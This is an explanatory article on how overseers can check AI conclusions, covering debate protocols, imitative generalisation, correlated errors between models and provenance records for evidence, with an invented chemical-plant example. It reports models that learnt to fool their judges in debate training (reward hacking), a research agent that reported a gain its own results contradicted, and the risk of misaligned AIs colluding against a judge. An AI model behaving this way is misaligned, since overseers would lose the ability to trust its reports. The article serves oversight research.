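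In this version, Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then break up that claim the same way, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains more points the further Bob's probability was from the truth, but loses points if she named the wrong direction.

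Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice offers a hundred claims and neither agent knows which one is false. Bob gives each claim a 99% probability of being true and adds that one of them is false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing.

For an honest prover to be sure of winning, two conditions must hold. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim, and the argument must be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability requires that

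$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If somebody chose that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being overturned, and the majority would change every time. So ρ is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4.

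The limit has to hold however the errors are related, which makes the idea useful to an overseer even without a debate. Suppose the case against the plant holds if at least three of the five reports are genuine, and each has a 6% chance of being fake. If the fakes are independent, the case fails only 0.2% of the time. However they are related, the average number of fakes is 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, so three or more reports can be fake at most 10% of the time. An overseer who doesn't know how the fakes are related can use 10% as the upper limit.

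This protects against reports that turn out to be false together, but not against double counting, because five reports can all be true and still repeat the same observation.

If only fragile arguments support a true conclusion, the prover can lose, so the method may reject conclusions that both AIs can identify as correct. A chain of seven necessary steps, for example, has a ρ of 7. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have about a billion. A system with a thousand reports would have to divide them into small groups and treat the relations between groups as further claims.

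The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, not each verdict. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of the method with trained language models, using questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

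### Can a debater expose false independence?

Suppose Alice claims that the five reports about the plant are independent. If two of them name the same witness, Bob can point to both passages and the judge can confirm the overlap in a minute. A vaguer claim, such as that the reports come from "separate sources", is easier to defend because Alice can later say she meant only separate publishers. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a claim and questioning that copy later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust the claim's meaning to fit.

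If Bob finds no shared origin, the judge should be more confident that the reports are independent, but how much more depends on the records Bob has. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and Bob never persuades the judge of a shared origin that doesn't exist. If complete records would let Bob find 80% of shared origins, finding none should raise the judge's confidence to 83%, because that result is five times as likely when the reports are independent. If Bob has only the texts and finds 20% of shared origins, finding none should raise it only to 56%. The judge should give no weight to an allegation of overlap without evidence, because Bob has a reason to make one every time.

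A weak correlation across many reports is much harder to expose. If the errors in the hundred faint reports have a correlation of 0.05, the reports provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones, and the probability of guilt is roughly 36% instead of 99.9%. The correlation doesn't appear in any single document, so Bob would need a record of about 1,500 past cases to show that one pair of sources has a correlation of 0.05 rather than zero. Pooling the records of all the sources would take fewer cases, but the judge would then have to assess a statistical analysis instead of reading a document.

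Barnes and Christiano encountered a related problem in debates. An honest debater might know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a 50% probability leaves out the fact that they can't both be true. They solved this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones, so that B gets 0% if A is true. That is also the right way to combine related reports, but it only works if the debater knows about the relation.

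### Judging the background beliefs instead

Debate is best suited to knowledge that a debater can justify step by step. An experienced inspector may recognise a suspicious plant because they have seen hundreds of others, yet be unable to give an argument for it. AI models learn many things from data in a similar way.

Paul Christiano proposed that people judge a readable set of background beliefs, which a machine then applies to more evidence than anyone could read. He called this *learning the prior*, and others call it *imitative generalisation*. Beth Barnes's post *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as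 "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but people find the second rule far more plausible.

The method therefore searches for the text *z* with the highest total of

$$\log P(z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find the text. The second adds up how well the text predicts each known label *y* from its photograph *x*, as judged by people who assume the text is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so people don't have to make every judgment themselves. People then use the highest-scoring text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to label the rest as they would.

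For chemical plants, *z* might describe how makers of the banned chemical differ from makers of pesticide, and which sources tend to copy one another. Suppose a rule based on the plants' registration numbers fits past inspections 8 times better than a sensible rule, but people find the sensible rule 1,000 times more plausible. When fit and plausibility are combined, the sensible rule scores 125 times higher. An overseer could read *z* and object to a particular belief without opening the files on every plant.

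The proposal depends on finding a *z* that people can read and that contains what the model has learnt. A few pages might describe dog breeds, but nobody knows whether words can convey what a model has learnt about protein folding. Searching for such a text is also hard, because there is no simple way to calculate which small change would improve a draft. If *z* grew to the size of a library, people would need debate or another AI's help to use it, and the problem of obfuscated arguments could return.

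Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People would then need to be sure that the part labelled "husky" doesn't really detect snow. Barnes's closest working example is OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures that show what the parts of several image models respond to. Its makers learnt a lot about dog breeds from it, but it isn't clear that people could use all the information in the models. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

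### What happens when AIs debate

The original paper tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw just a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In a 2022 experiment, debates between people didn't significantly help judges answer questions about long stories. A year later, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first case in which training models to debate made judges more accurate.

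Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In one version it read only Alice's solution, and in another it also read a critique by Bob, who scored whenever the judge rejected the solution. A third version used the correct answers instead of a judge.

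| What decided the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who read the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. More importantly, having a critic kept accuracy near its peak later in training, whereas without one the model learnt to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this.

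The critic, too, learnt to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that even then the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. A word limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle flaw, such as an overlap between ten sources.

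*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates persuasion from content by giving debaters a fixed plan for the evidence, claims and conclusion, and varying only the style of argument. An overseer could apply this idea by reading both sides' arguments after software has rewritten them in the same plain style.

Other experiments used debate to check answers without training the debaters. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic could agree with the proposed solution instead of always attacking it. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, a solution and one critique worked as well as a debate with several rebuttals. An overseer with little time might therefore do best to read one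 good critique.

Most of these recent tests used problems with definite answers. None of the tests measured whether a critic could expose double counting or wrongly weighted evidence. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to extend their work to tasks without clear answers, where a stronger AI judge's verdicts might be used in place of known correct answers.

Training an AI with debate also differs from giving an overseer a debate to read. After training, Kenton and colleagues' system would deliver only one debater's solution, without the other's critique. An overseer could ask for the full debate, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned AIs could cooperate to fool the judge.

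*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that must hold for debate training to make an AI research agent safe. The agent must be good at debate, that skill must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors. The last condition is hard to meet when a single verdict could start a war or close a factory.

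### When a second AI agrees

The simplest check is to ask a second model whether the first is right. Its agreement is weaker evidence if the two models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

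Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, another company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An overseer who used them as independent checkers would have had almost no second opinion.

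To see how this affects a second opinion, suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and give the same answer. The middle row below is only an illustration, because it combines Kohli's error correlation of 0.39 for a panel of AI judges with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which comes from a different study.

| How the two models' errors are related | Agreed answer is right, four choices | Agreed answer is right, yes or no |
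|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.39, and 60% of shared errors match when there are four choices | 92% | 87% |
| Second model always copies the first | 80% | 80% |

Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the plant makes the banned chemical, because two wrong answers always match. On such a question, disagreement changes the overseer's confidence more, because each model then has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the correlation. In the middle row, agreement raises confidence from 80% to 87%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%.

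A checker's errors can also distort its assessment of another model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own were wrong. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

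An overseer should therefore use past cases with known answers to measure how often the checker and the first model are both wrong on the same case. The checker should also work from the original files, because if it reads only the first model's summary, any misreading there will carry over into its check, however different the two models are.

It also helps to ask the checker for something that a person can verify. Asking "Which of these five reports came from the same person, and where is that recorded?" could lead the overseer to the employee's email. Even a checker that makes many mistakes can be useful for this, because the overseer can read the email instead of trusting the checker. Asking "Is 96% right?" produces a second opinion, and people who tend to look for confirmation may stop checking once they get it.

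## What must be recorded for a fused conclusion to be auditable?

An overseer can reliably find out which of the five plant reports came from the same person only if somebody recorded their sources when the reports came in. *Provenance* is the record of where a report came from and what people or machines did to it on the way. Reconstructing it later may be impossible because, as Bara proved, no rule based only on the reports can always tell copies from independent accounts.

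### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for such records. It defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document, an image or a bottle of river water. An *activity*, such as a laboratory test, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

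Named relations connect the three. For example, the former employee wrote an email (*attribution*). An AI summariser read it (*usage*) and produced the report on the plant's electricity use (*generation*). The report's content came from the email (*derivation*). An auditor who follows these links back from the electricity report and from the ingredient report reaches the same person both times.

W3C's PROV standard distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, an AI system may open forty documents and base its conclusion on five. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in AI agents, also separates the evidence available to an agent from the evidence it relied on. An auditor needs both lists, because the other thirty-five documents may include something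 relevant, such as a clean inspection. PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, so a person or a program has to judge that and can get it wrong. It therefore helps that PROV records can have their own provenance, which identifies who wrote them.

### How the inputs combine

A list of inputs doesn't show how a conclusion depends on them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) solved this problem for databases in *Provenance Semirings* by representing each input as a letter. They multiply the letters for inputs that a result needs together, then add the terms for alternative ways of reaching that result.

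Suppose the claim that the plant shipped the banned chemical needs both the manifest, *m*, and the customs log, *c*. Its provenance is *mc*. If a confession, *f*, would also establish the claim by itself, the provenance is *mc* + *f*. When the manifest turns out to be a forgery, the auditor sets *m* to 0 and sees that the claim now depends on the confession alone. (A *semiring* is any set of values that people can add and multiply by the usual school rules, without subtraction. The letters can therefore stand for counts, for true and false, or for events with probabilities.)

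Now suppose two reports repeat what origin *s* supplied, and one report comes from origin *t*. Counting every derivation gives

$$s + s + t = 2s + t$$

A system that merges repeats adds the rule that *s* + *s* = *s*, and gets *s* + *t* instead of 2*s* + *t*. A shop needs the duplicates to total its orders, but someone weighing evidence usually doesn't. If each letter stands for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, a system that starts at a probability of 10% will reach 75% if it counts 2*s* + *t*, and 50% if it counts *s* + *t*. The lower figure is right if the two reports are copies. If they are separate readings of one document, neither expression gives the right figure, which lies between the two.

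Green and colleagues show what a bare list loses. In their example, two results have the same list of inputs, *r* and *s*, but different provenance:

$$2r^2 + rs \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2s^2 + rs$$

If *s* proves false, the result on the left still holds because two of its three derivations use only *r*, but the result on the right fails. An overseer who gets an AI report with a list of sources at the end can't tell which case applies.

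The algebra comes from databases, where any one derivation is enough to establish a result. Evidence about the plant supports a conclusion only to some degree, so the expression can record the structure of the argument, but somebody still has to supply the weight of each piece of evidence.

### Tracing a claim back to its sources

Logs of what a system did can also leave out why it drew a conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a case in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and the system still reported an improvement in efficiency. The logs recorded what it had run, but independent evaluators spent hours working out how its conclusion had come to contradict its results.

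The paper proposes that research agents build a graph as they work. Source nodes hold an excerpt, an address and a time. Reasoning nodes hold an inference and the name of the model that made it, and claim nodes hold the statements in the final report. Each link records whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. A supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1.

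Four measures then describe how auditable a report is. The paper illustrates three of them with a question about whether access to documents makes language models more accurate, which an agent answers with four sources and three claims:

| Measure | Definition | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | 0.33 | 1 |
| Soundness | Share of citations that support their claim strongly enough | 0.25 | 1 |
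| Visible contradictions | Share of the real conflicts between sources that the system reports | 0 | 1 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim | – | – |

These scores illustrate the definitions and don't come from an experiment. The paper also doesn't report how long audits take, which matters most to a busy overseer. It suggests counting the steps and sources behind a claim instead, but one subtle inference can take longer to check than ten simple ones.

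The plant's five reports could score perfectly on the first three measures and still mislead. Nothing comes before a source node, so the graph stops at whatever page the system read. Three web pages that repeat the employee's story would appear as three separate sources. To show that they share an origin, the graph would have to continue back to the employee. The measure of contradictions is also a problem, because someone must find the conflicts the system missed before calculating what share it reported.

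### Four levels of disclosure

How far an audit can go depends on what the system discloses about its reports. Bara distinguishes four levels. Applied to the plant, and assuming that different origins are independent, they narrow the answer as follows:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can decide | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The reports alone | Very little about independence | 25% to 96% |
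| The origin of each report | Three reports go back to the employee | 75% to 96% |
| Every step from origin to report | Two of those three only repeat the employee's statement | 75% |
| The steps and a model of dependence | How much to count reports that partly overlap | One figure in every case |

Knowing that the three reports came from one employee does not establish how much evidence they contain, because one person can make several observations. If the employee only told a story, the three reports count once. If the employee had read the order book and the electricity meter and watched the production line, the reports might contain more than one report's worth of evidence.

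The record of steps would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show how much weight to give three observations by one possibly dishonest person. That weight depends on how strongly we assume the errors in the observations are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the three reports are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and the probability of guilt is 84%. Bara argues that, in general, auditors need both a record of where the reports came from and a model of how they depend on each other.

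### A sample record for the chemical plant

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes separating the reading of each source from the combining of results. A language model reads each source and fills in four fields: the hypothesis the source bears on, a reliability grade, a rationale and the provenance. Fixed arithmetic then adds up calibrated log-likelihood ratios. According to Bara, Wu also groups sources that share an upstream origin and discounts each group by the effective-number formula.

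This separation lets an auditor check the reading and the arithmetic independently. It also avoids a hidden inconsistency. Wu shows that if a system adds up raw weights and accepts any conclusion above a fixed total, the probability it effectively requires changes with the number of sources it consulted.

A record for the plant could extend those four fields. All the details here are invented:

| Report | Origin | Saved copy | Likelihood ratio | Dependence |
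|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's statement | Former employee, interview on 4 May | Recording and transcript | 3 | – |
| Order for the ingredient | Same employee, email of 6 May | Email | 1, given the statement | Repeats the statement |
| Night-time electricity use | Same email | Email | 1, given the statement | Repeats the statement |
| New exhaust scrubbers | Satellite image of 11 May | Original image file | 3 | Assumed independent; the image analyst had not read the statement |
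| Chemical trace in the river | One bottle, filled on 14 May | Laboratory report with the words "may contain" | 3 | Assumed independent; the employee had no access to the bottle |

The rest of the record covers the conclusion as a whole:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10%, from past inspections of similar plants |
| Search that found nothing | Customs records from January to June, for exports of the chemical; likelihood ratio 0.9 |
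| Search that nobody could run | The plant's own order book; no effect on the result |
| Calculation | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, or 73% |
| Dissent | A technician thinks a farm upstream explains the river trace; if so, that report has a ratio of 1 and the result is 47% |

The customs search's ratio of 0.9 is based on the assumption that the search would have found exports from one in ten guilty plants and from no innocent ones. Without the dates and the database, an auditor couldn't judge that assumption or repeat the search. The order book has no effect on the probability, but the next inspector can use its entry to see where to look.

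The saved copies let an auditor read the laboratory's original wording even if a page has changed. The entry on dissent shows that whether guilt is more likely than not depends on one disputed judgment. If the employee retracts the statement, software can find all three reports that depend on it, remove them together and recalculate the result as 47%.

The column on dependence goes beyond what Directive 206 requires of American intelligence analysts, and it is the one that prevents double counting here.

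### How often the evidence is missing

An auditor often can't check such a record because the files behind it are missing. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 repositories from an automated research system. Each was supposed to contain a report, the code and the experimental results. The researchers could not reliably verify 92 of them. In 79 cases the data or the trained model was unavailable, in 10 the code was missing, and in three there was no report.

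Missing files don't show that a report is wrong, so the researchers classed these cases as unverifiable and audited the other 96:

| Result of the audit | Repositories, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The code or settings conflicted with the report | 28 |
| The reported figures could be reproduced | 33 |
| The figures could be reproduced and nothing conflicted | 25 |

Eight repositories therefore produced the right figures even though their code didn't match the report. An auditor who only reran the experiments would have passed all eight. Of the original 188, only 25 (13%) passed both checks. All 188 came from one research system, so the rate for other systems could be quite different.

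A saved file can also be unusable. In one repository, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page instead. A rerun of the remaining steps gave a quality score of 30.66, not the reported 32.24. ReAgent, Shen and colleagues' automated auditor, correctly classed the rerun as blocked instead of treating the lower score as a contradiction. Somebody should open every saved copy when it goes into the record, while there is still time to replace it.

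ReAgent reached the same verdict as the human auditors on both the code and the rerun for 71% of the repositories. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, did so for 35%. ReAgent can therefore help people decide where to look, but it is still wrong about more than one repository in four.

### Keeping the evidence outside the model

Many AI systems keep what they have read only in the model's *context*, the text it can see while it works. As that text grows, the model may use some parts of it more than others, and an auditor would have to search all of it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative called ProClaim, which keeps its evidence in a separate file.

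ProClaim searches for papers and extracts facts that bear on a claim. It stores each fact in a file with its source paper and a label: supports, refutes or neutral. The model reads and changes the file by writing short programs, so it doesn't paraphrase the stored facts again at each step. A small, separate judge model decides whether the collected evidence is sufficient. If not, ProClaim searches again, for up to four rounds.

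The test used 718 claims from databases that experts maintain, on subjects such as interactions between proteins and whether an object is a planet. The researchers worked out the right verdict on each claim from the experts' records. ProClaim was right on 73% of the claims, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex. Codex did better on one set of protein claims, scoring 86% to ProClaim's 80%. ProClaim scored 52% on claims about atomic nuclei, where the other two systems each scored below 25%, mostly because they declined to answer.

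On a sample of 200 claims, the researchers took the design apart:

| Version | Gave the right verdict |
|---|---|
| ProClaim | 77% |
| Evidence file, but an instruction to use all four rounds instead of the judge | 65% |
| No evidence file, but the same fact extraction | 63% |
| No evidence file and no fact extraction | 60% |

The file alone seems to add little. Most of the gain appears when a judge reads the file and decides whether to continue, although the versions without the file also differed in how they searched. A model given the same papers in different forms was more accurate with the extracted facts (77%) than with full texts (70%) or abstracts (65%), so a compact record doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

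Ai and colleagues measured whether the verdicts were right, but nobody tested whether people could audit them more easily. The file links facts to papers, but two papers can report the same experiment. In one of the five sets of claims, the researchers labelled a claim as supported only if at least five papers agreed, so a system that counted overlapping papers as separate might have been no less accurate on that set. An audit would also require the file to record each fact's origin and likelihood ratio.

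### What a record can miss

Even a complete history of every report can't prove that the reports are independent. The satellite image and the river sample have separate origins, so an auditor would find no link between them, but a lawful pesticide process might explain both the scrubbers and the trace. Bara gives similar examples, such as two sensors affected by the same environmental noise. It is best to record independence as an assumption, with a reason, and recalculate without it. If the image and the sample counted as one report, the sample record's 73% would fall to 47%, so this assumption is worth checking.

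If reports count for more when they seem independent, a source gains by hiding where its report came from or by setting up a second company to repeat it. Bara considers it an open problem to design rules under which nobody gains by lying about where reports come from.

If an AI system might give a false account of its work, a separate program can keep the record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that works from the captured log of an agent's session, including its messages, commands, files and outputs. Fixed rules turn the log into basic records. A second AI agent then groups these records and adds links such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports". These links can be wrong, so the auditor can open the basic records behind each link.

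In one of the two LEDGER demonstrations, an agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. The agent then noticed that it hadn't checked how the function should handle missing inputs, so it made a correction and tested that too. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behaviour. The researchers didn't test LEDGER on users, so it is unknown whether it makes people faster or more accurate. LEDGER could show that an agent had read an employee's email, but not that the employee had invented the figures in it.

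Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests that if readers treated AI outputs without sources as weak evidence, developers would have a reason to build systems that disclose their sources. It also warns that such a scheme seems most useful once many people have adopted it, and that AI errors can accumulate along a chain of sources. If software identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will trace a ten-link chain correctly only about 60% of the time.

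**The model's training.** Even if a record shows that a model received only the employee's statement and summarized it, the model could have added or corrected something from memory. Bara argues that a summary counts as a pure copy only if we assume the model's memory contributes nothing about the question.

Bara checked for this in the experiment on fictional companies by having the model estimate each company's revenue from its name alone. The estimates had almost no relation to the true figures. For a real plant, the record should include the answer the model gives without any reports, and the model's exact version. If the model already flags the plant without the reports, the record should also list its memory as a source, even though nobody can trace that memory to a particular page.

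**Secrecy.** A journalist may want to prove that two reports came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography could help. Each party would commit to a hidden list of origins, and a mathematical proof would show that the lists don't overlap. But a single informant listed under two code names would still count as two people. An inspector allowed to see the names could catch that, as Lord Butler's committee could when it read Britain's intelligence on Niger, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

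The record must include how much weight each input had in the conclusion, as well as the inputs themselves. Asking the model to explain its weighting is unreliable, because it may write a plausible explanation for a number it reached some other way. Wu's separation is more reliable. If software calculates the conclusion from the recorded likelihood ratios, those ratios are the weights that produced it, whatever the model writes about them.

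The auditor must still judge whether 3 is the right value for the river report. Results from past plants can help if the record states what kind of report it was, so that someone can find similar ones. For the hundred faint reports, the difference between 1.1 and 1.0 is too small to detect from one plant's record. An auditor would need records from many plants, in the same format, along with what turned out to be true of each plant.
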